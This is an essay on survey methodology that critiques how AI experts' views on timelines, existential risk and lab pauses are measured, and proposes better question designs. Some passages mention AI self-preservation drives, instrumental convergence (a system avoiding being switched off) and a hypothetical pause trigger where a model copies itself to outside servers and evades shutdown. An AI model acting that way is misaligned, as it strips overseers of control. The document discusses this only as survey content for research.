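One possible explanation is that people without a firm view avoid extreme answers in whichever format they get. If asked about fixed years, an unsure researcher might put the chance at 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 60% within 50. If the probability rises steadily between those last two points, it reaches 50% after 40 years. If asked instead when the chance will reach 50%, she might say 20 years because that sounds moderate. Her answers would contradict each other, since the chance within 20 years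 can't be both 30% and 50%, but each respondent used only one format throughout the survey, so none could notice the conflict.

Some evidence from other subjects favours fixed probabilities. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) asked 1,147 people recruited online to forecast quantities such as the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble. When people gave values for fixed probabilities, their accuracy in the first survey had a correlation of 0.58 with their accuracy in the fifth. When they assigned probabilities to fixed ranges of values, the correlation was 0.26.

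This makes fixed probabilities better for identifying good forecasters, which is the main use Zhu and colleagues recommend. It doesn't show that the typical forecast is closer to the truth, and accuracy was measured differently in the two formats. Fixed probabilities confused some participants, who entered their five values in reverse or another impossible order. An exchange rate a few months ahead is also much easier to think about than the abilities of machines in 2050.

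The choice of deadline can make people who disagree about timing appear to disagree about danger. Karger describes in the interview how the institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. The concerned group put the existential risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. For the next 1,000 years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance to a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. Besides extinction, this set included the loss of at least half the human population together with a large fall in wellbeing, so the longer deadline explains only part of the convergence. Many of the sceptics apparently expect the danger to come after 2100, but the figures for 2100 alone could make it seem that they consider AI harmless.

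### Why a share of the panel is not a probability

LEAP's first survey, reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), used a less familiar format in which panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, and robots in some modern homes can load a dishwasher, though not as fast as most people. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

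Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress that had taken place. They didn't estimate how likely each scenario was. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute at first presented these shares as probabilities, so experts seemed to be giving rapid progress a 23% chance.

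The share of a panel expected to choose a scenario can be very different from the probability that most of the panel will choose it. Suppose there are only two scenarios, slow and rapid, and that Ana and Ben both give 30% as the expected share of panellists who will choose rapid. Ana is sure that AI in 2030 will be hard to classify and that 30% of panellists will call the progress rapid. Ben thinks there is a 30% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose rapid, and a 70% chance that nobody will. Their answers match, but the probability that most of the panel will choose rapid is 30% for Ben and zero for Ana.

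Ben's answer also depends on how he understands the task. He predicts 30% if he averages over the possibilities, but 0% if he names the share he thinks most likely. If he became slightly more optimistic about AI and put the chance of rapid progress at 51%, the share he thinks most likely would jump to 100%.

Even when people do average, the predicted share depends on how well they expect the panel to recognise each scenario:

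predicted share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Here *p* is the probability that rapid is really the best match, *a* is the share of panellists who would choose it if it is, and *b* is the share who would choose it even if it isn't. If *a* is 80% and *b* is zero, a predicted share of 23% implies a probability of 29%. If *a* is 90% and *b* is 20%, the same 23% implies a probability of only 4%. The predicted share is certain to equal the probability only if the whole panel would answer correctly whether or not rapid is the best match.

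One of the report's authors, replying to critics in a personal capacity, defended the format. The author argued that although there is no objective test of which scenario fits 2030 best, the panel's verdict will be a definite number, so the institute can reward accurate predictions. The author also cited research on using a crowd's judgement where no objective answer exists, and said the results could be expressed as the probability that a scenario would be the best match.

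That is a good reason to ask the question this way, but it doesn't justify relabelling the answers. The institute changed its wording after further criticism, in which the pseudonymous blogger titotal seems to have played an important part. According to a comment on the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, the report now describes the average expert as expecting 23% of panellists to say that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The institute also updated the announcement.

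### Whether the slow scenario was slow enough

Critics also objected to the scenarios. Panellists could not choose "none of these", and there was no scenario in which progress stalls. One critic thought the slow scenario was nearly AGI, if not AGI outright, and pointed out that forecasters on the site Metaculus didn't expect the kind of household robots it describes until mid-2032. Another worried that calling such a world "slow" would influence how respondents thought about AI's current abilities.

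The report's author replied that "best matching" covers futures slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one, and that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. Panellists also didn't have to expect every advance on the list. More scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and other LEAP questions cover a wider range of outcomes. Some people had complained of the opposite problem, that the slow scenario had already come true.

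Calling the slow scenario AGI seems an exaggeration, since in it AI rarely solves difficult research problems and its novels need heavy rewriting by people. But if "slow" also includes a world in which progress stops, as the defence implies, the 28% can't be cited as the share expected for the advances the scenario describes. That figure combines panellists who would choose "slow" because the description fits with those who would choose it because there was no slower option. The author agreed that the report should mention the "best matching" condition with the results.

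The set of options may also have affected the predictions. The average shares for slow and rapid leave 49% for moderate. A panellist with no strong view could reasonably assume that the institute had put the most likely future in the middle. If the three options had been stagnation, slow and moderate, that panellist might have given slow the largest share. We can't tell from a single set of scenarios whether this happened.

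### Quoting a single median

Across all LEAP questions, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median alone shows neither of these, nor does it show the question format, which moved the central answer by decades or by several orders of magnitude in the examples above.

The claim that AI researchers expect machines to outperform humans by 2047 presents a 50% chance as a firm expectation. It also omits the 17-year gap between the dates produced by two ways of asking the question, and the much later date for occupations. It would be more accurate to say that researchers in 2023 gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, and the same odds for every occupation by 2116.

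Changes between surveys can be more reliable than the dates themselves. Asking about fixed years produces later dates, yet the respondents who received that format in 2023 put the date by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in the 2022 survey. Researchers' expectations therefore moved closer to the present, whichever format one prefers, although the size of the move remains uncertain.

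No such comparison is available for the extinction estimates, because all three versions of that question asked researchers for a probability without examples of rare events. Anyone who quotes the 5% should mention that format.

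## Worries that experts volunteer and risks they endorse when asked

O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in an empty text box, whereas the extinction questions specified the danger.

An *open question* has no answer options, so it records what comes to mind first. In a *rating*, people judge each risk on a list, so their answers show which risks they accept as serious once named. In a *forced choice*, people pick one or a few risks from a list, so their answers show which risks they put ahead of the rest.

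The same opinions can produce different percentages in different question formats. Suppose that 3 out of 100 researchers consider extinction the greatest danger from AI, 27 rank it second or third, 40 rank it lower but still take it seriously, and 30 dismiss it. If they answer accurately, 3% will name extinction when asked an open question about the greatest danger, 30% will include it when asked to choose three dangers, and 70% will rate it as a serious concern when asked about it directly.

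### Sorting 3,718 written answers

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 AI preprint authors to take a survey. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started it. AI Impacts cites 4%, which matches the 4,260 people whose answers O'Donovan and colleagues analysed. Of these, 3,718 wrote something in the text box.

The team tried software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher drew up categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team refined them before applying them to the rest. They ended up with 51 categories and assigned up to three to each answer. The table shows the four most common categories and five that relate to advanced or unsafe AI.

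| Category | What it covers | Share of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | Intentional harm by criminals or members of the public | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | AI replacing human workers | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control | 4.0% |
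| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Safety | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning | 1.0% |

The category shares add up to about 137%, which means many respondents who were asked for one worry mentioned two or three.

Each share is small because there are so many categories. The average is 2.7%, and existential risk ranks 16th at 3.4%. A coarser list would have produced larger shares. For example, the team counted a fear of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" under disempowerment, whereas the AI Impacts question treats severe disempowerment as equivalent to extinction.

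The last five categories in the table add up to 12.0%, or less if some answers belong to more than one. That is a generous upper limit for existential worries, since someone concerned about alignment may only fear that a bank's software will make bad decisions. About twice as many answers, nearly 25%, mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

Karanam, the team's primary coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents who mentioned misuse described a specific use, which left the intentions, actors and consequences ambiguous. "Misuse" might mean a student getting a chatbot to write an essay or a terrorist getting one to design a virus. The team put such answers in a broad "misuse" category, separate from "malicious use". The distinction is not sharp, since the team's own example of misuse, a worry about a powerful tool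 in "the wrong hands", sounds malicious. A researcher who feared an engineered pandemic but wrote only "misuse" would not have been counted as mentioning existential risk.

Karanam acknowledges that sorting the answers by hand involved subjective judgement. The paper describes discussions within the team but no test of whether a second person, working separately, would have sorted them the same way. Moving 37 answers into or out of the existential risk category would change its share by one percentage point.

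### Whether existential risk is a low priority

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that only 3% of AI researchers "prioritise existential risks", and that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. Karanam writes that the survey suggests AI researchers are not concerned about the existential threat. But she adds that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

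A single written answer doesn't show how much a person worries about anything else. Only 8.8% of written answers mentioned misinformation, but 77% of researchers selected it from a list of ways in which AI could harm people's lives, as Tech Brew (2025) reports. Only 4.0% wrote about privacy, while 65% selected the use of personal data without consent. The written answers therefore don't show that the other researchers are unconcerned about misinformation, and the same applies to existential risk.

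The list question also differed in that respondents could select several harms and only had to think that AI *could* cause them. We also can't estimate how many researchers would select existential risk from a list by scaling up the 3.4%, because the share for misinformation was about 9 times as high on the list as in the written answers, while the share for personal data was 16 times as high.

The description of AI as "normal technology" is also hard to reconcile with the finding that 51% of the researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, and someone can expect human-level AI without expecting superintelligence, but even a technology that only matches people on most tasks would hardly be normal.

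A better argument for the low-priority reading is that someone who really believed AI had a 5% chance of ending humanity would presumably worry more about that than about fake news. Since so few researchers mention this risk unprompted, the probabilities they give in other surveys may have little to do with what they care about. Even among researchers who considered AGI inevitable, only 5% wrote about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not consider it inevitable.

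However, people don't necessarily worry in proportion to expected harm. A researcher may worry most about a problem she already sees happening or feels partly responsible for.

The AI Impacts survey offers some support for a modest version of the claim. Grace and colleagues described an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. In 2023, 54% of respondents considered this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they generally didn't think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. In the same survey, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

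Researchers can therefore take a danger seriously without putting it first. Answers to the open-ended question support the conclusion that few researchers put existential risk first, but not that researchers are unconcerned about it.

### Ratings of eleven scenarios

In another part of the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues showed 1,345 researchers eleven scenarios and asked whether each scenario deserved no, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The table shows some of the ratings next to the closest categories from the O'Donovan survey.

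| Danger | Written answers, O'Donovan survey | Substantial or extreme concern, AI Impacts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of false information | 8.8% | 86% |
| Dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 10.6% (all malicious use) | 73% |
| Worse economic inequality | 3.8% | 71% |
| Catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals | 4.0–7.4% (existential risk, alignment and control) | More than 30% |

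The respondents and the descriptions of the dangers differ between the columns, but one would expect gaps this large from the question formats. Respondents who wrote about inequality in the text box had to leave out most other worries, whereas those who rated it an extreme concern could give the other ten scenarios the same rating.

The rating's wording also made it easier to express concern. Three of the four options indicated at least a little concern, and respondents had to say how much concern a scenario *deserves*, not whether they worry about it themselves. Grace and colleagues add that a scenario could seem concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. The 86% for false information may be partly due to deepfakes already existing. A researcher who rates an AI catastrophe as a substantial concern may think it would be terrible but is very unlikely.

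A list also steers people towards what is on it. Respondents could add a scenario of their own, but only 115 did. The eleven scenarios did not include hype, privacy or the opacity of AI models, yet each of these came up in about 4% to 5% of the written answers in the O'Donovan survey. Most people probably just rate the scenarios they are given, so the small number of additions doesn't show that the list covered their main worries.

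Naming a catastrophe may also suggest to respondents that it deserves some concern, which fits Dietterich's complaint in Scientific American about the survey's framing. But this effect doesn't fully explain the ratings, because they differed between scenarios. The catastrophe caused by an AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh out of eleven for extreme concern, behind misinformation, inequality and biased AI systems.

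### Three choices out of 24

In the MIT Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues used a forced-choice question to ask all the experts, whatever their field, which three of the 24 risks they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030.

| Risk | Share who chose it |
| --- | --- |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality (people no longer agreeing on basic facts) | 21.6% |
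| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received about 12.5% of the answers. The most popular choice received about twice that, so the experts shared some weak preferences. The percentages are consistent with 213 answers, which would mean 57 people chose weapons and cyberattacks.

The other 73% may still have been worried about weapons and cyberattacks. An expert could agree with the panel's 21% estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from that risk and still have three greater concerns.

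As with the written answers, the percentages depend on how finely the list divides the subject. Disinformation and the loss of consensus reality, for example, are closely related. If the list had combined them, between 22.1% and 43.7% of respondents would have chosen the combined risk, depending on how many chose both, and it might have come first by a wide margin.

The choices also didn't match the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among the choices but twentieth in severity. Competitive dynamics had one of the highest severity ratings but wasn't among the five most popular choices. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks outside an expert's own field may come to mind easily, or that experts care about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The wording may also have contributed, because someone asked what will cause harm may choose a cyberattack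 instead of the race between companies that made it possible.

### A general duty without an agreed danger

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked respondents whether they agreed or disagreed with nine statements, a format closer to that of the GovAI survey. Most of the people he invited had published at the NeurIPS conference. For five of the statements, the table gives the share of respondents who agreed and the average rating for each profession, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

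| Statement (some shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
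| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The 77% appears as 78% in the paper's abstract. In the same sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, which readers could miss if a headline presented the 77% as evidence that experts fear a catastrophe. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% of them must have agreed with both statements, because 77% and 43% add up to 120%.

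Those people's views may be consistent. An engineer can think that newspapers exaggerate the chance of a disaster and also that the people who build AI should try to prevent one. "Be concerned about" can mean anything from worrying seriously to running a few extra tests. In his table of results, Field even shortens it to "consider", which is much weaker.

The statement also doesn't specify the catastrophe. At least 26% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks without agreeing that advanced AI will develop self-preservation drives, so they may have had other dangers in mind. When Field asked an open question on the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent replied that people expect it to come from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", such as fake news and growing inequality. Another was more worried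 about corporations that use AI unethically. Both could agree with the statement, as could someone who fears a machine that resists being switched off.

The averages by profession show how a question about a general duty can hide a dispute. Safety researchers and people in industry were one point apart on the duty to be concerned, but two points apart on whether the risks are overstated. Safety researchers also strongly rejected the idea that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while academics were close to neutral. However, the safety researchers' averages could all have come from a group of only seven people. The professions were also closer on self-preservation drives than on the duty, so a claim about a mechanism doesn't always divide them.

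### Unfamiliar terms for familiar ideas

Field also measured how well the experts knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek similar means. For example, a system that makes paperclips and one that cures diseases would both have a reason to avoid being switched off, because neither could achieve its goal afterwards.

More than 37% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, though the abstract wrongly gives the figure as 21%. In the detailed results, 21% knew the term well or fairly well and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves 16% who knew a little about it. The 21% and the 16% make up the 37%, and some of the 63% had also heard of the term.

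More people agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge (51%) than knew even a little about instrumental convergence (37%), the theory behind that claim. At least 14% therefore agreed with the claim while knowing the theory at most by name.

That isn't necessarily a sign of ignorance, because people can know an idea without knowing its textbook name. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", the principle of choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data, though many of them have presumably trained models this way.

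But the 51% doesn't measure support for instrumental convergence either. Someone could agree with the statement because animals, or robots in films, have a drive to survive. Someone who accepts the theory could also disagree, because a system that calculates that it should stay switched on doesn't need a "drive" that emerges "spontaneously".

If Field had used the technical term in the statement, most respondents would have had to guess what it meant. His agreement scale had no "I don't know" option, so many would probably have chosen the neutral answer, and their unfamiliarity would have looked like balanced judgement. GovAI's "I don't know" option at least made such unfamiliarity visible. Plain language avoids the problem, but it allows people to agree with a claim for reasons that have little to do with the theory.

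Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Among experts familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems that become more capable than people), 15% thought that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the other experts.

The influence could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and safety researchers learn these terms at work. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, then asked for their views again and found that they had barely changed. This is slight evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments, but only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, and a short passage can't replace years of reading.

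### What each result can support

| Result | Supported | Not supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.4% wrote about existential risk (O'Donovan and colleagues) | Few AI researchers name existential risk when asked for their greatest worry. | AI researchers are not concerned about existential risk. |
| 86% rated false information as a substantial or extreme concern (Grace and colleagues) | Most AI researchers think the spread of false information by AI deserves serious concern. | False information is what most AI researchers worry about most. |
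| 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks (Saeri and colleagues) | The panel didn't agree on which risks matter most. | Most of the panel considers AI-enabled weapons a minor risk. |
| 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (Field) | Most of these experts think catastrophic risks deserve technical researchers' attention. | Most of these experts expect a catastrophe, or agree on what would cause it. |
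| 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge (Field) | About half of these experts expect advanced AI to develop such drives. | About half of these experts accept the theory of instrumental convergence. |

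## Writing questions that test whether agreement holds

Schuett and colleagues report that 47 of the 51 experts in the GovAI survey agreed that companies should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Of those 47, 38 agreed strongly, and nobody chose "I don't know", even though the statement doesn't specify what counts as sufficiently dangerous, what a pause involves or who orders it. To learn how many experts would still agree with an actual rule, a survey team has to write out the rule and find which details cause experts to stop agreeing.

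### Adding one detail at a time

The team starts with the original statement, word for word, so that the new results can be compared with those from 2023. Each later version adds one detail to the version before it.

| Step | Detail | New wording | Other values to try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | AGI labs should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected. | – |
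| 1 | Capability and test | … if a model copies itself to outside servers and evades shutdown for 24 hours in at least 10 of 100 simulated trials. | 1 of 100 trials; 50 of 100 trials |
| 2 | Who decides | An independent auditor runs the trials and decides whether the model has reached this level. | The company's safety team; a government agency |
| 3 | What stops | The company stops training that model but may continue its other work. | It stops training all new models; it only delays the release |
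| 4 | When work may resume | Training may resume once the auditor confirms that new safeguards stop the model in all 100 trials. | After three months in any case; when a regulator gives permission |
| 5 | Cost | The pause is likely to last six months and cost the company $1 billion in revenue. | One month and $100 million |
| 6 | Rivals | Competitors may continue to develop similar models during the pause. | Competitors with similar models have to pause too |

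By the last step, the statement has grown from 13 words to 99:

"AGI labs should pause the development process if a model copies itself to outside servers and evades shutdown for 24 hours in at least 10 of 100 simulated trials. An independent auditor runs the trials and decides whether the model has reached this level. The company stops training that model but may continue its other work. Training may resume once the auditor confirms that new safeguards stop the model in all 100 trials. The pause will probably last six months and cost the company $1 billion in revenue. Competitors may continue to develop similar models during the pause."

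Step 1 fixes a capability, a test and a pass mark together because each means little without the others. The last column lets the team change the pass mark without changing the capability or the test. The first sentence also describes the danger, so experts can weigh it against the cost when they reach step 5.

The sixth detail could easily matter most. One obstacle to best practices that participants listed at GovAI's workshop was that companies might give up profits for safety only if their competitors did the same. Schuett and colleagues also call it an open question whether a coordinated pause is feasible.

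How far agreement falls when a detail is added depends on the details that came before. Experts might accept a cost of $1 billion on its own and reject it once they know that competitors will carry on. Agreement would then fall at whichever of these two details the team added second. Giving a random half of the respondents steps 5 and 6 in reverse order would show whether the order matters.

The series also turns the general statement into a rule in only one way. An expert who rejects the last version might accept one with a regulator instead of the auditor. The questionnaire should therefore end with a question about which version of a pause, if any, the respondent would support.

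### Separating detail from strictness

Most of the steps make the proposal both stricter and more detailed, so either change could cause a fall in agreement. A two-by-two design separates the effects by randomly giving each expert one of four versions, which vary strictness and detail independently.

| | Lenient | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **General** | AGI labs should pause briefly if extremely dangerous capabilities are detected. | AGI labs should pause for a long time if even slightly dangerous capabilities are detected. |
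| **Detailed** | AGI labs should pause the training of a model for two weeks if it evades shutdown for 24 hours in at least 50 of 100 simulated trials. | AGI labs should pause the training of a model for one year if it evades shutdown for 24 hours in at least 1 of 100 simulated trials. |

Surveys tend to lack the detailed but lenient version. It differs from the strict version beside it only in the length of the pause and the pass mark, so the two are equally specific.

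Here are two invented sets of results.

| Version | Agreement if strictness matters | Agreement if detail matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General and lenient | 90% | 90% |
| Detailed and lenient | 88% | 70% |
| General and strict | 60% | 85% |
| Detailed and strict | 55% | 65% |

In the first set, adding detail lowers agreement by 2 to 5 points, while adding strictness lowers it by 30 to 33. In the second, detail lowers it by 20 points and strictness by only 5. A survey that compared only the first and last versions would show a large drop in both sets, 35 points in the first and 25 in the second, but wouldn't show which explanation was right.

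The design is weakest in the general row, because experts can interpret the same wording differently. One may take "briefly" to mean a weekend and another three months, so the general lenient version may not be as lenient as the detailed one. The team could ask a separate small group to rate how much each version demands of a company, then adjust the wording until the two versions in each column get similar ratings. The match will still not be exact, because how strict a general statement is depends partly on how each person reads it.

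With 50 people per version, each main comparison is between two groups of 100, because the group for detailed wording includes everyone who saw a detailed version, whether strict or lenient. Showing that detail lowers agreement *more* when the proposal is strict requires far more people.

### Asking which version people had in mind

After the original statement, and before anyone sees a detailed version, the survey can ask what respondents were picturing:

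Researchers could follow up by asking respondents, "When you answered, who did you imagine would decide that a model was too dangerous?" The options would be the company, an outside auditor, a government agency, someone else, and "I had nobody specific in mind". Similar questions could ask how long respondents imagined the pause would last and whether they assumed competitors would pause too.

This directly checks whether people agree because they fill in details they like. Suppose 47 people agree with the general statement, and 20 of them imagined the company deciding, 12 imagined a regulator, and 15 imagined nobody in particular. If most of the 20 then reject the version with a regulator, and most of the 12 reject the version with the company, the general wording hid a disagreement about who should decide. If both groups accept both versions, leaving out that detail did not hide a disagreement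 between them.

People may make up an answer afterwards to seem thoughtful, which is why the last option matters. If a large share of respondents chose it, that would mean they approved of the idea of pausing without picturing how a pause would work.

### Choices between proposals and trade-offs

Respondents who tend to agree with every proposal can't do so if they have to choose between two that conflict. For example, researchers could ask whether a company that finds a dangerous capability in a model it is training should (A) stop training until an auditor approves its safeguards or (B) continue training but not release the model until then. Both options sound responsible, so respondents who want to look good or tend to agree have little reason to favour either one.

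Asking people to choose between two options has the opposite weakness, because those who dislike both must still pick one. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of public preferences, avoids this by showing respondents two proposals for regulating AI side by side and asking which they prefer, then how far they support or oppose each. Asking experts both questions would make it easy to identify those who prefer one proposal but oppose both.

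If the team wants to keep an agreement scale, it can include a statement with the opposite meaning. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI by averaging three answers on a seven-point scale. One statement was "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", another was the same sentence with "oppose", which was reverse-scored, and the third expressed support for public campaigns to slow AI down. If a respondent marks every statement one point too high out of habit, the reversed item cancels one of the other two, and the average rises by a third of a point instead of a full point. Publishing the answers to the opposed pair separately would also show how many people agreed with both statements.

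Trade-off questions measure how much an expert would give up. In the simplest kind, experts choose a limit, as in "What is the longest pause you would support under this rule?", with the options "none", one, three, six or twelve months, and "as long as it takes". The answers to this one question show what share of experts would accept each length. If 85 of 100 experts would accept at least one month, 60 at least six months and 25 at least a year, reporting that "85% support a pause" would be accurate but incomplete.

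The listed options can influence the answers, since people may choose one in the middle. Showing each expert one randomly chosen length and asking whether they agree with it avoids this, but requires a separate group of experts for each length.

### Vignettes and conjoint experiments

A vignette is a short description of an imaginary case. For example, a company finds in March that its new model evades shutdown in 10 of 100 trials. Its main competitor is about two months behind. The safety team wants to stop training, while the head of research thinks the problem can wait until release. What should the company do?

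Researchers can randomly vary one fact in a vignette, such as whether a competitor is two months or two years behind. Vignettes show whether people apply a principle when a case calls for it, and they suit experts who dislike endorsing abstract rules. But vignettes also include details that can sway answers. A respondent may side with the safety team because the head of research sounds careless, so researchers should keep such details the same in every version or leave them out.

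A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. In the task from *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, one proposal aims to protect people from harm by AI and comes from government authorities at the national level. The other aims to strengthen innovation and comes from technology firms at the international level. The pause rule has six details with two possible values each, which makes 64 versions, too many for one expert to rate. Each expert instead sees a few random pairs, and the researchers compare the ratings of rules that had an auditor with the ratings of rules that had the company's safety team. The other five details vary at random, so their effects cancel out on average.

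This design gets many ratings from a small panel. If fifty experts each judge eight pairs of rules, they produce 800 ratings, about 400 for each value of each detail. The sample is still only 50 people, and the analysis has to treat each expert's 16 ratings as related.

A conjoint experiment avoids attributing a change in support to whichever detail was added last, but its results are easy to misread. It measures how much a feature changes support on average across the rules shown, not the share of experts who support any particular rule. An effect near zero can mean that experts are indifferent to the feature, or that two groups of equal size feel strongly about it in opposite directions. Combining features at random can also produce contradictory rules, such as a pause that ends automatically after three months but needs a regulator's approval to end. Researchers have to exclude these combinations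 and report that they did.

For the pause statement, the step-by-step series is better for testing whether agreement with one realistic rule holds, while the conjoint experiment is better for learning which details matter when the rule hasn't been decided.

### Reasons, uncertainty and pre-tests

An expert who disagrees with the pause rule may find it too strict, too weak, unworkable or unclear. The GovAI survey didn't ask for reasons, but a follow-up question with those four options and a text box would take each person a few seconds. In 2023, only two people disagreed with the pause statement and two were neutral, so it would be mostly useful to ask the people who agreed what would make them withdraw their support.

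The survey should also split "I don't know" into "I don't understand the proposal well enough" and "I understand it but can't judge it". Nobody chose "I don't know" for the original statement, probably because it required so little judgment. Once the statement specifies 10 of 100 trials, many experts will reasonably doubt whether that is the right number. If agreement falls from 92% to 75% while "don't know" rises from zero to 15%, most of those who stopped agreeing are unsure rather than opposed, and more evidence about the test might persuade them.

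Pre-tests in which people think aloud, like those AI Impacts runs, can catch misunderstandings before the survey begins. With the pause rule, a tester might ask whether "outside servers" includes a copy inside the company's own cloud account, which clearer wording would fix. A tester might also assume that the company has ordered the model to escape. That assumption could change the answer completely, because a model that escapes only on instruction is less alarming than one that escapes on its own.

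A single interview can reveal that a question's wording allows a misreading, though a handful can't show how common that misreading is. In a small field, the testers should be people who know the subject but won't be invited to take the survey, such as doctoral students, because an expert who has discussed every version aloud can't answer the questions as if seeing them for the first time.

### Random groups or the same people twice

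The cleanest way to compare wordings is to give each expert one version of the question, chosen at random. Experts don't see the other versions, so those versions can't affect their answers. However, this design needs many respondents and can't show which experts would have answered differently under another wording.

When everyone answers both versions of a question, each person serves as their own comparison. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) reports six studies in which this design mostly gave the same results as showing each version to a separate group, with much greater precision. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) describes a larger test, which repeated six classic experiments with 13,163 Americans and randomly assigned people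 to answer once or twice. But in that test, effects were about 20% smaller when people answered twice.

Three of the six experiments compared two wordings of a question, so they are the most relevant here. One asked about opening a methadone clinic either a quarter of a mile or two miles from the respondent's home, changing only the distance. Across these three experiments, the effect shrank by about 15%, though that could be due to chance. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, fell by more than half in every sample. Halving it by adding respondents would take four times as many people.

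If agreement truly falls by 20 points, an attenuation of 15% would reduce the measured fall to 17 points. For a panel of 50 experts, the gain in precision is worth that small distortion. But the evidence comes from the American public. Experts on AI policy may notice more quickly that the survey is testing their consistency, and may care more about appearing consistent.

Putting more questions between the two versions probably won't help. Jordan and colleagues varied the number of questions in between and found that it hardly mattered. If anything, effects shrank slightly more when the versions were further apart.

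The order of the statements needs more care. Suppose 90% of experts agree with the general statement when they see it first, and 70% agree with the detailed one when they see that first. People who have just agreed with the general statement want to be consistent, so 80% of them accept the detailed one. People who have just rejected the detailed statement are less willing to accept the general one for the same reason, so only 80% accept it.

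| Order | General statement | Detailed statement | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General first | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Detailed first | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| First answers only | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

Randomising the order doesn't solve this, because the fall is 10 points in both orders, so the average is also 10. Using only each respondent's first answer gives the correct fall of 20 points.

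Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out when combining the answers is safe. The effect of the first question on the second answer is called carryover. If the carryover differs by δ between the two orders, the combined estimate is off by half of it:

combined estimate = true effect + δ/2

In the example, seeing the general statement first raises the second answer by 10 points, and seeing the detailed one first lowers it by 10. The difference δ is 20, so the combined estimate is −20 + 10 = −10. The error would have cancelled out if both orders had raised the second answer by the same amount, but respondents who want to be consistent shift it in opposite directions in the two orders, which biases the estimate.

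Researchers often run a statistical test for carryover and combine the answers if it finds none. Liu and Zhang advise against this, because this test is weaker than the test for the effect itself. They took real data from an experiment on "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" and lowered the second answers in one of the two orders by 0.2 points on a three-point scale. The test didn't detect the change.

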